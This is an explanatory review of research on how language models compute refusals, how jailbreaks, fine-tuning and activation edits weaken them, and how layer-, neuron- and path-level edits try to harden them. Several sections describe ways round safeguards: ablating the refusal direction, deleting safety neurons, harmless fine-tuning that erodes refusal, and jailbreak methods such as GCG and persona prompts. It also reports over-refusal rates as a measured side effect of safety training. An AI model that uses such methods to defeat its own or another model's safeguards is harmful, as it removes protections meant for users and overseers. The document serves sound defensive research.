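# Path-level and layer-level interventions for robust safety behaviour in language models

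## How safety behaviour is computed, attacked and edited

Companies that release large language models usually train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. These refusals come from the same computation as every other answer, and anyone with a copy of the model can inspect that computation and change it to weaken or strengthen them. To make refusals survive attack, is it better to edit a single layer of the network or the path through which the refusal signal travels?

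A layer-level intervention edits one layer of the network, or a few layers chosen without working out how they feed each other. In a path-level intervention, researchers first trace how components in successive layers affect one another, then edit the components on that path. The case for tracing depends on how information moves through a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

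### Inside a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta). After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers and vectors it computes along the way are called activations. Its weights are the numbers in its matrices, which it learns during training and which stay the same from one text to the next.

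Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP. The attention block has several heads that work in parallel, each copying information from earlier tokens to the current one. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. A neuron is one of the numbers between the two multiplications. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a neuron as a pattern detector that adds more of its own fixed vector to the block's output the better the input matches its pattern.

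Neither block replaces the token's vector. Each one adds to it:

x ← x + attention(x), and then x ← x + feed-forward(x)

The running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing and holds the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it, so layer 20 can use what layer 3 wrote even if the sixteen layers in between did not use it. The channel is also crowded. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their output.

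So information has many ways to get from input to output. The smallest useful example, which Ferrando and colleagues work through, is a model with two layers, one simplified attention head in each and no feed-forward blocks. Write W₁ and W₂ for what the two heads do to a vector x, and U for the final conversion into scores. The output is then

xU + xW₁U + xW₂U + xW₁W₂U

There are four terms because the input can take four routes: it can skip both heads, go through either one alone, or go through both in turn. Each further block doubles the number of routes. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), a study of image-recognition networks with the same additive design, shows that n blocks make 2ⁿ routes and that deleting one block leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹. It also notes that most of the training signal travels along fairly short routes. A language model with 32 layers has 64 blocks and therefore 2⁶⁴ routes, roughly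 18 billion billion, half of which avoid any given block.

Half the routes may not carry half the influence, though. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) found that most of the training signal in a 110-layer image network came through routes only 10 to 34 layers deep. They also found that the routes did not depend strongly on each other, which would let a network keep working after it loses one. Experiments would be needed to show whether this carries over to refusal in a language model. The sum above also holds only for the simplified model. In a real transformer, attention and neurons respond non-linearly, so changing one route alters what the others carry.

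An edit to the residual stream itself affects every route, because all routes run through the stream. Removing a signal after layer 12, for example, makes it unavailable to all later layers unless one of them recomputes it from what remains in the stream. Much of the disagreement over single-layer edits is about how often this recomputation happens.

### How a model learns to refuse

A model that has only been pre-trained to predict text refuses few requests. Developers then train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair prompts with target responses and adjust the weights until the model gives those responses high probability. The model learns to refuse if some of these pairs match harmful prompts with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a training mix with only about 5% refusals was often enough for the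 model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely.

Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons, typically between a better and a worse response to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model to people's rankings of responses and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a reward model, as *RISA* (2026) explains. Meta trained Llama 3 with supervised safety examples and then with DPO. At both stages, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it included "borderline" prompts, which resemble harmful ones but deserve a helpful answer. Without such prompts, a model starts to refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal.

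The choice of training method affects the result considerably. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) safety-trained three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters from scratch, using supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written-out reasoning, and a preference method called ORPO. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B. Attack success is the share of attack attempts that produce a harmful answer, which is an imperfect measure.

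| Training | Attack success, StrongREJECT prompts | Over-refusal, XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Supervised | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% |

ORPO looks best on both measures among the trained versions. Some of its lead may come from its training data, which was 11,179 prompts built from a safety dataset, while the supervised runs used 20,000 mostly harmless prompts. ORPO still refused about a third of the harmless test prompts.

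OpenAI has since moved away from refusal as the goal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the training used for GPT-5, which rewards each response with its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer receives no reward, however useful it is, while a partial but safe answer can receive more than a bare refusal. Research on editing models' internals still mostly aims to produce plain refusals.

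### How refusal fails

A jailbreak prompt is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. In tests that the non-profit FAR.AI published as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding a jailbreak that worked on most harmful requests in a domain cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack tried. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning can also erode refusal, even when the new data contain nothing harmful, and sometimes after as few as 100 examples. Someone who controls the running model can also manipulate its activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing one direction from the residual stream effectively disables refusal. That direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful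 and on harmless requests.

A jailbreak prompt needs only a chat window, but manipulating activations requires access to the model itself, and fine-tuning requires either that access or a provider that offers fine-tuning as a service. The last two therefore mainly threaten open models. Safety can also be weakened unintentionally. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that changing activations for harmless purposes can make jailbreaks easier. One mechanism it proposes is that the change makes refusal phrases less likely in the first few words of the answer, and the rest of the answer tends to follow its opening. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) points instead to a partial overlap between the refusal direction and the vectors that people add for other purposes.

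Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at two positions in prompts given to three open chat models. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, after some fixed formatting tokens, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

To check that harmfulness and refusal were separate signals, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests and asked the model whether each could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to leave it at no, even though that push makes a model refuse ordinary requests. They also found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place, and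 that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal. In those cases, a defence could still use the harmfulness signal to recognise harmful requests.

### Editing activations and editing weights

The simplest activation edit adds a vector while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is a direction such as the refusal direction, and α is the strength. Researchers call this steering. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the original model returns when the vector is no longer added. However, steering requires extra computation at every run and tuning for each model, and it tends to increase false refusals. A weight edit changes the matrices once, and the edited model then runs without any added steps. Its side effects can be hard to predict or undo, and Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for preferring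 steering in *REINS*.

The two kinds of edit are closer than they look. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, repair models that have lost some of their refusals through fine-tuning on medical, legal or financial text. They take a matrix W that writes to the residual stream and replace it with

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

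where r is the refusal direction of the original model and Π keeps only the part of the output that is most active on harmful prompts. For an input x, the old output was h = Wx. Multiplying out gives

h′ = h + βr, with β = α rᵀ Π h

This is steering along r at a strength that varies with the input. The algebra is exact, but only experiments can show whether β stays near zero on harmless prompts, as expected, because that depends on where harmless activations lie.

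In a preliminary test on a medical version of Llama 2, Chhabra and colleagues applied a simpler form of the edit, without Π, to a single layer. The success rate of GCG, an automated attack that optimises a string of added text, fell from 31% to 4%. This was the best overall result from six combinations of direction and layer, so it somewhat overstates how well the method works, but the one-layer edit still held up well against a strong attack.

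### Suppressing harm and strengthening refusal

An edit can weaken the activations that support a harmful answer or strengthen those that lead to a refusal. Both require finding the right activations, which is hard to do by looking at single neurons because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works as long as few concepts are active at once. Silencing a neuron because it responds to weapons may also disrupt the network's handling of the other things that neuron responds to.

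A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to pull these mixtures apart. In the form that *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) sets out, an encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

where M and b come from training and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then rebuilds x from c. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and also rewards having few non-zero entries in c, and under that pressure many entries, called features, come to stand for something a person can recognise. To edit the model, one changes a feature's value and passes the result back through the decoder. The tool has known faults. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a feature stays silent on text where its concept is plainly present because a more specific feature has taken over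 that case. An edit that relied on the general feature would miss it.

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), stronger boosts to two refusal features of Llama 3.1 8B made the model refuse more unsafe prompts, but also more safe ones, and lowered its scores on ordinary benchmarks. Ding and colleagues add that a boost alone can be too weak if the features supporting the harmful answer stay active, especially when the request is part of a plausible-looking task. If those features are only suppressed, the model may produce broken text instead of a refusal, which a test that counts only harmful answers will record as a success. Their method therefore combines boosting and suppression. For each harmful prompt, it finds the features that support the beginning of the harmful answer and sets them to zero throughout the response, and it adds refusal features over the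 first few tokens only. On two small Qwen models, this reduced harmful answers and increased the number of proper refusals.

All of these edits act on directions or features that researchers selected without tracing a route between them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TraceRouter* that this is a basic weakness, because harmful content travels through several layers and can bypass an edit to isolated neurons or features. They conclude that a defence should cut the path instead. According to the paper's lay summary at the machine-learning conference ICML, the results need broader replication. Even if harmful content does spread over many layers, it doesn't follow that a defence must cut the whole path, since one well-placed edit might still stop it.

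## Interventions on a single layer, direction or set of neurons

Many edits to refusal start from the refusal direction, which researchers usually measure in the residual stream at one layer and one token position:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They can then add the direction to an activation h, which makes refusal more likely, or project it out, which makes refusal less likely:

h′ = h + αr (adding)

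h′ = h − r̂r̂ᵀh (projecting out)

As before, α is the strength. The vector r̂ is r rescaled to length 1, and the number r̂ᵀh is the amount of h that lies along r̂.

### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows what the formulas do, although real activations have thousands of dimensions. Suppose activations average (4, 5) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The component along r̂ is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 for the harmful average and 1.4 for the harmless average.

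A harmless request with activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 along r̂. Adding r moves the activation to (5, 5) and raises the component to 7. That is higher than the average for harmful requests, so a model that refuses when this component is high would now refuse. For a harmful request that starts at (5, 5), projecting out r̂ subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂.

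Adding a vector shifts every request's activation by the same amount, so harmful and harmless requests stay the same distance apart. This is one reason why steering that blocks more jailbreaks also tends to block more harmless requests. Projecting out r̂ removes a different amount from each request. It goes further than making a harmful request look harmless, because it reduces the component along r̂ to 0, while the harmless average was 1.4.

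### One direction or several

The 2024 paper that disabled refusal by removing a single direction also found that adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Both edits worked across many open chat models. Later research has supported the main result but narrowed its scope.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions it takes to control refusal. They replaced r with a set of up to five directions, stacked as the rows of a matrix V. Adding then becomes h′ = h + Vᵀα, where α holds one strength per direction, and projecting out removes the part of h that lies in their span. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough to switch safety refusals on and off, and further directions added little. Three extraction methods gave distinct directions with similar effects, so a defence that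 guards only the standard refusal direction might leave others open to attack.

The result did not extend to refusals caused by an instruction to refuse everything, including harmless questions. Even five directions failed to control these refusals reliably. Each condition had only 50 test prompts, but the contrast between the two kinds of refusal appeared in both models.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, but those for safety refusals were closer to each other than to those for refusals over missing information or abilities. Steering along any of them still led to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Projecting out directions gave less clear results, because several components of refusal remained.

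An intervention that uses a single direction can edit more than one layer. Wang, Miehling and colleagues added their directions at a single layer, which they chose using validation prompts, but projected them out across the middle third of the network, or about 11 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Even an edit to a single layer affects every later layer, because those layers take the changed residual stream as input. To compare methods, one has to know which layer the direction came from, which layers the method edits, and which layers change as a result.

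### SafeInt: one edited layer

*SafeInt* (2025) is close to a single-layer edit. Wu, Chen and colleagues first looked for a layer at which different jailbreaks resemble each other. At each layer of four open models, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish ordinary requests, plainly harmful requests and jailbreak prompts from the GCG attack. Accuracy stayed above 95% from layer 10 or 11 onwards. They also tested the same classifiers on jailbreaks from two other attacks. Accuracy then stayed above 90% at most layers in three of the models, but mainly in the middle layers in Vicuna-7B, an older chat model with weak safety training.

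They picked layer 12 for their main experiments based on this evidence, without searching for the best layer. In a later sweep of layers 10 to 20 on Vicuna, attack success was lowest at layer 13, where the classifier also generalized best to unfamiliar attacks. This agreement gives some support for choosing a layer this way, though it comes from one model.

The edit changes the last token's activation:

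h′ = h + Uᵀ(Wh + b − Uh)

The rows of U are a few unit vectors at right angles to each other. The product Uh gives the amount of h along each row, and the formula replaces those amounts with Wh + b, leaving the rest of h unchanged. Both earlier edits are special cases in which U has a single row. Setting the new amount to zero projects that direction out of h, and setting it to the old amount plus a constant adds a fixed multiple of the direction. Because SafeInt learns U, W and b, the size of its edit can depend on the request.

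SafeInt edits only layer 12, and is trained to make the representations of jailbreak prompts resemble those of plainly harmful prompts at later layers. In Vicuna, these are layer 15 through the last layer; in Llama 2, only the last layer is used. Another loss penalises changes to the representations of requests that are not jailbreaks. SafeInt therefore relies on all the layers after layer 12, more than half the network, to carry the correction forward.

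On 50 harmful requests, the edit reduced the success rate of GCG against Vicuna from 90% to 0%. It also reduced the success rate of TAP, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, from 84% to 8%, and of translating requests into other languages from 30% to 4%. Against Llama 2, which was already much harder to attack, the success rate of all six attacks fell to 0%. Vicuna's MT-Bench score for answer quality fell from 5.21 to 5.09 out of 10, and Llama 2's barely changed. The evaluation did not include a benchmark for over-refusal.

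Wu and colleagues also ran two attacks that optimised their prompts against Vicuna with SafeInt applied. GCG still failed every time, and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts, succeeded on at most 6% of requests. Few of the single-layer or neuron-level defences have been tested this way. The test was small, so GCG's zero successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. Both attacks were also standard methods, not ones designed to get around SafeInt.

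Layer-specific editing changes the weights of selected layers. Wu and colleagues describe such methods as making a model forget harmful knowledge. The repair that Chhabra and colleagues tried on a medical version of Llama 2 also edits the weights of one chosen layer, but it strengthens refusal rather than removing knowledge.

### ROSI: one direction, every layer

ROSI also takes its direction from a single layer, but it edits the whole network. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, compute the refusal direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and keep the layer whose direction works best on validation prompts. They then change every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, which means at least two per layer:

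W′ = W + α r̂ w̄ᵀ

where w̄ is the average of the rows of W. The change needs no training.

For an input x, the new output is Wx + α(w̄ᵀx)r̂, the old output plus a push along the refusal direction. Since w̄ is the average row of W, w̄ᵀx is the average entry of the old output Wx. The push is therefore proportional to that average and reverses when the average is negative. Abu Shairah and colleagues explain the formula as a steady push towards refusal on a typical input. But the algebra does not guarantee this, because it does not link the average entry of a block's output to harm, so the case for ROSI depends on its test results.

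The results are good for such a simple edit, but they vary between models. On WildJailbreak, a large set of jailbreak prompts, attack success fell from 14.8% to 1.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 90.7% to 36.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 93.7% to 61.5% in Qwen2.5-3B. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test changed by less than one point in all nine safety-trained models. Most models still answered at least 97% of ordinary instructions, but the smallest, with half a billion parameters, dropped from 98.6% to 91.4%. Ordinary instructions are an easy test of over-refusal, since few of them resemble harmful requests.

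The researchers also tried ROSI on "uncensored" models, which their developers had fine-tuned to comply with every request. Because these models have little refusal signal to measure, the researchers extracted the direction while a system prompt told the models to refuse harmful requests, then removed the prompt. ROSI raised an uncensored Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on plainly harmful requests from 65.8% to 100%. Jailbreaks that assign the model a persona still succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%, so perfect refusal of direct requests was a poor guide to robustness. The jailbreak prompts in these tests were fixed in advance, so the results do not cover an attacker who adapts to the edit.

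### HARC: training harmfulness and refusal together

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) builds on the finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. It compared the two directions layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B. They were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers, between about 20 and 28. At layer 27, different types of successful jailbreak affected the two signals differently. Persona prompts lowered the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, while requests disguised as code lowered both. Prompts rewritten by another model lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stayed active, which is evidence against the idea that the refusal signal alone decides whether a model refuses.

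While the model was writing its harmful answer, the harmfulness signal came back strongly for the persona and rewritten prompts, and more weakly for the code. Chua and colleagues therefore train on the prompt and the response together. For a harmful prompt, they measure how closely the activation at the end of the instruction points along the harmfulness direction (p_harm), and how closely the activation at the end of the prompt points along the refusal direction (p_ref). The loss is

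L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

which reaches zero only when both values are at least m. For a harmless prompt, the loss penalises any positive value of either. A matching pair of losses covers the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the response. Further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones. The formula simply adds two separate penalties, so the "coupling" in HARC's name comes from raising both signals on the same prompts.

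HARC measures these losses at two layers at first and later at four, choosing layers where harmfulness and refusal are furthest apart and where each concept looks similar in prompt and response. The four layers were 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B. Training changes only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, in the attention and feed-forward blocks. Training signal from a loss at layer 27 also reaches adapters in earlier layers, and the terms that depend on the final answer reach adapters throughout the network. The coupling loss is measured in a two-dimensional subspace. Chua and colleagues describe HARC as confined to that subspace, but the loss does not strictly limit training to it. In practice, the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions changed little before the chosen layers, and most of the change persisted in the layers after them.

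The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Attack success is averaged over four jailbreak methods, and capability over five benchmarks. RepBend and circuit breakers are two other methods that retrain a model's activations.

| Training | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, CoCoNot | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% | 66.8% |
| Supervised refusals | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% | 64.7% |
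| DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 22.1% | 64.5% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 80.5% | 55.1% |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 5.4% | 66.6% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 67.0% |
| HARC and DPO | 1.5% | 10.0% | 19.5% | 66.0% |

DPO and RepBend stopped more attacks than HARC here, but they refused far more harmless requests. Supervised training used the same data as HARC, so the gap between those two rows is fair evidence that the coupling loss helps. In Qwen2.5-7B, HARC cut attack success from 63.2% to 13.3%. Adding DPO, which had helped in Llama, raised it to 26.0%.

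HARC was much less effective against one type of attack than the averages suggest. In Llama, success rates for the three methods that rewrite, persuade or use nested fiction fell to 6% or less, but the rate for requests disguised as code fell only from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues attribute this to such requests producing hardly any harmfulness or refusal signal, which leaves the loss little to amplify. They did not test attacks designed against HARC, but they found that fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo the defence. They think the narrow edit that protects the model's other abilities also makes HARC easier to reverse.

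### Scoring and tuning neurons

Neuron-level methods select individual neurons spread over many layers. These neurons can span the whole network without forming a path, because the methods score each neuron separately and do not test whether one affects another.

SN-Tune is the usual point of comparison. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, define a neuron more broadly than most researchers do, as any single row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention. They score neuron N on a request x by setting it to zero and measuring how far the layer's output moves:

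score(N, x) = ‖h without N − h‖

A neuron counts as a safety neuron if its score passes a threshold on every harmful request in a set. These neurons made up less than 1% of the parameters. In Llama 2, 77% of them were in attention blocks, and the ones in the first ten layers mattered most.

To check the selection, the researchers switched off about 0.5% of neurons in Llama 2. The average rate of harmful answers rose from 4.2% to 87.2%, while switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 6.0%. Average capability fell by less than two points. This comparison is good evidence that the chosen neurons are necessary for refusal, but weaker evidence that they serve only safety. The score used to choose them is based only on harmful requests, so it would also pick out a neuron that matters for every request. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) used a different method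 to find safety neurons and reported that they overlap heavily with the neurons behind helpfulness.

SN-Tune then trains the selected neurons and freezes everything else. It needs only 50 examples of refusals and one pass through them. In Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate across direct requests and three jailbreak methods fell from 65.5% to 2.0%, with no loss on capability benchmarks. However, ten passes reduced both Llama 2's harmful answers and its capability score to zero. The researchers also did not compare SN-Tune with tuning an equal number of random neurons, although they ran the equivalent control when switching neurons off.

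Fine-tuning on harmless data could undo much of the benefit. Training on grade-school mathematics raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 41% in the ordinary Llama 2 chat model and to 38% in the version with SN-Tune. With RSN-Tune, a variant that leaves out safety neurons the model also uses for general text, the rate was 26%.

Other groups have not reproduced SN-Tune's large gains. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average attack success rate of 50.4% for models with SN-Tune, slightly worse than the 44.5% for the original models. Different prompts, judges and training settings may explain part of the gap between these results and the gains first reported for SN-Tune.

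NeST, their own method, looks for neurons that separate harmful from harmless requests. In every layer, it records each feed-forward neuron's strongest response to a prompt and trains a linear classifier to label the prompt as harmful or harmless. It keeps the neurons with unusually large positive weights in that classifier (more than three standard deviations above the layer's average) and groups those that respond to similar prompts. Training then learns one shared change u for each group:

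wᵢ′ = wᵢ + u(group of i)

where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i. Sharing keeps the number of trained values to about 0.4 million on average, and the changes merge into the original weights afterwards.

Across ten text models, NeST lowered attack success from 44.5% to 1.1%, although its training data contained direct harmful requests and no jailbreaks. With a different model as judge, attack success fell from 17.0% to 3.9%, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the judge. Accuracy fell from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU and from 74.0% to 69.1% on the science questions of ARC. The over-refusal rate was only 0.9%, but the test questions came from the same collection as the harmless training examples and were not chosen to resemble harmful requests.

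It is unclear how much of this success comes from choosing the right neurons. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same data gave almost the same result, 1.0%, so the data could account for most of the success. Training an equal number of random neurons would help settle the question, but Behrouzi and colleagues did not report such a test. They also limited attackers to sending prompts, which excludes attacks on the model's internals.

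*NeuronTune* (2025) adjusts neuron activity while the model runs, amplifying safety neurons and damping neurons tied to general usefulness. In *SafeNeuron*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) do nearly the opposite of SN-Tune by freezing the safety neurons and training the rest of the network with DPO, so that refusal no longer depends on a few units that an attacker could delete. They then deleted the identified safety neurons and sent each model 313 harmful prompts. The original Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 279 of them, a version with ordinary DPO to 245, and the SafeNeuron version to 183. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the counts were 270, 255 and 56, respectively.

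## What counts as a path

Path-level methods and neuron-level methods such as SN-Tune both edit neurons in many layers. The difference between them is easier to see if we draw the network as a graph.

### Nodes, edges, paths and circuits

A node is any part of the network that takes an input and computes an output. It can be an attention head, a whole feed-forward block or a single neuron, depending on how finely researchers divide the model. An edge is a link through which one node's output becomes part of another node's input. *EAP-GP* (2025) defines a node's input as the sum of the outputs of all nodes with an edge to it. This matches how blocks read the residual stream.

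*Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) represents GPT-2 Small, an early 12-layer language model, as a graph with 158 nodes: 144 attention heads, 12 feed-forward blocks, the input and the output. Each node has an edge to every later node, except that heads in the same layer are not connected to each other, which gives 11,611 edges.

A path follows edges from one node to the next. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) requires it to run from the input to the output, while many safety papers use the word for shorter chains, sometimes of only two neurons. If each attention head is a separate node, a path can cross each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers in 26 ways (through one of the 12 heads or none, with or without the feed-forward block). This gives 26¹² full paths, about 95 million billion.

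A circuit is a part of the graph that accounts for some behaviour, and it usually contains several paths. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a circuit that continues repeated text. If the name "Dursley" has already appeared and the model reads another "D", the circuit makes "urs" a likely next token. One head marks each token with the token that came before it. A head in a later layer uses those marks to find what followed "D" last time. Neither head can do this alone, so the circuit depends on the edge between them as well as on the heads.

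One unbroken path may be enough to produce a behaviour, so an edit meant to remove the behaviour has to interrupt every path that can produce it. Li and colleagues call a set of edges that does this a cut, and contrast it with the path along a circuit, which most researchers look for.

### Removing a neuron and removing a link

A network with four neurons can show how these edits differ. Neuron A has an activation of 2 and feeds neurons B and C with a weight of 1 each, so B and C also have an activation of 2. Neuron D has an activation of 1 that does not depend on A. The harmful output is B + D = 3, and the benign output is C = 2.

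| Edit | Harmful output | Benign output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
| Set A to zero | 1 | 0 |
| Cut only the link from A to B | 1 | 2 |
| Set B and D to zero | 0 | 2 |

Setting A to zero removes two thirds of the harmful output but also removes all the benign output, because A contributes to both. Cutting the link from A to B reduces the harmful output by the same amount and keeps the benign output. Both edits leave D unchanged, so 1 unit of harmful output remains. Someone who traced only forwards from A would never find D, because D does not change when A does.

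Setting B and D to zero is the only edit in the table that removes all of the harm, and it has no side effects. B and D form a cut, with one neuron from each route. They are not a path because neither feeds into the other.

Setting B alone to zero would work as well here as cutting the link, because B has no other input and no other use. Real neurons usually have other inputs and other uses. Suppose B also received a signal from a fifth neuron, E, and passed it on for use in a benign task. Cutting the link from A would leave that signal in place, but setting B to zero would remove it.

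### From activation patching to path patching

Researchers find the important nodes and edges by changing them and watching the output. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, such as a harmful and a harmless request. They then repeat the first run with one activation replaced by its value from the second, and let the rest of the network recompute. The change in the output measures the node's total effect, including its effects through later nodes. If A were 0 on the harmless request, patching it would give the same result as setting it to zero (1 and 0).

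Testing components one at a time takes one run for every combination of prompt and component, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward blocks, so testing each of them on 256 prompt pairs would take about 270,000 runs. Nguyen and colleagues therefore worked in stages when they looked for refusal circuits in their safety-trained models. They patched whole layers first, ranked the parts of the five most important layers using an estimate that takes less compute, and then patched the feed-forward blocks and the five highest-ranked heads directly. These steps all measure nodes, so they show which parts matter to refusal but not which part feeds which. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues similarly object that ablating one part at a time, as some circuit methods do, loses the dependencies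 between connected parts.

Path patching changes only what one node sends to another. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes the original version, which has a sender and one or more receivers. Researchers first record the activations on both prompts. They then rerun the model on the first prompt, with the sender's output replaced by its output on the second prompt and the other parts held fixed. They save what the receivers compute and insert only those values in a final run. With A as the sender and B as the receiver, the example gives 1 and 2, the same result as cutting the link.

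Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₁ and f₂, that each add to a running total:

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

The input x appears four times, once for each route through the network. Giving each appearance its own label yields

y = x₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂ + f₁(x₃))

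One tests the route through both layers by replacing x₃ with the other prompt's input and leaving x₀, x₁ and x₂ unchanged. This works even when f₁ and f₂ are non-linear. It is more precise than patching nodes, because patching a node affects every path through it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to the repeated-text circuit in a model with two layers of eight heads. The simple account, one path from the marking head to the later heads plus the direct paths from the tokens, explained 28% of what the later heads contributed. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised the share to 49%. A sensible list of paths therefore left out about half of the effect, even in a tiny model and for a behaviour that researchers had already studied closely.

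A related test can show whether an effect passes through particular nodes. If we set A to zero but hold B at its original value of 2, the harmful output returns from 1 to 3, so all of A's effect on harm must pass through B. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports a similar test on refusal. Restoring the later feed-forward blocks removed part of the effect of an earlier change to attention. This is good evidence for a route from attention to those blocks, though the remaining effect suggests that there are other routes.

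### Fast estimates and scores for whole paths

Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with a gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as an activation changes. If an edge carries e on the first prompt and e′ on the second, then

change in output ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

where L is the output measure, for instance the score of a refusal word. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effect of every edge this way from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that yields the gradients.

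In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates correlated only weakly with the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. The method still recovered known circuits better than a slower search on two of three tasks. It seems good enough for shortlisting edges, but it is a poor measure of how much any one edge matters.

The gradient estimate can also miss an edge completely. Suppose the output is max(0, e − 1). As e goes from 0 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 2, but the gradient at e = 0 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to average the gradients at points between the two values of e. Here the gradient is 0 for the first third of the interval and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3. Multiplying this by the change of 3 gives the correct answer, 2.

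IPE, short for Isolating Path Effects, scores whole paths from input to output. To remove a path that runs from node a through node b, Brunello and colleagues first subtract what a sends to b, and then work out how b's output changes as a result:

Δa = −f_a(x_a)

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

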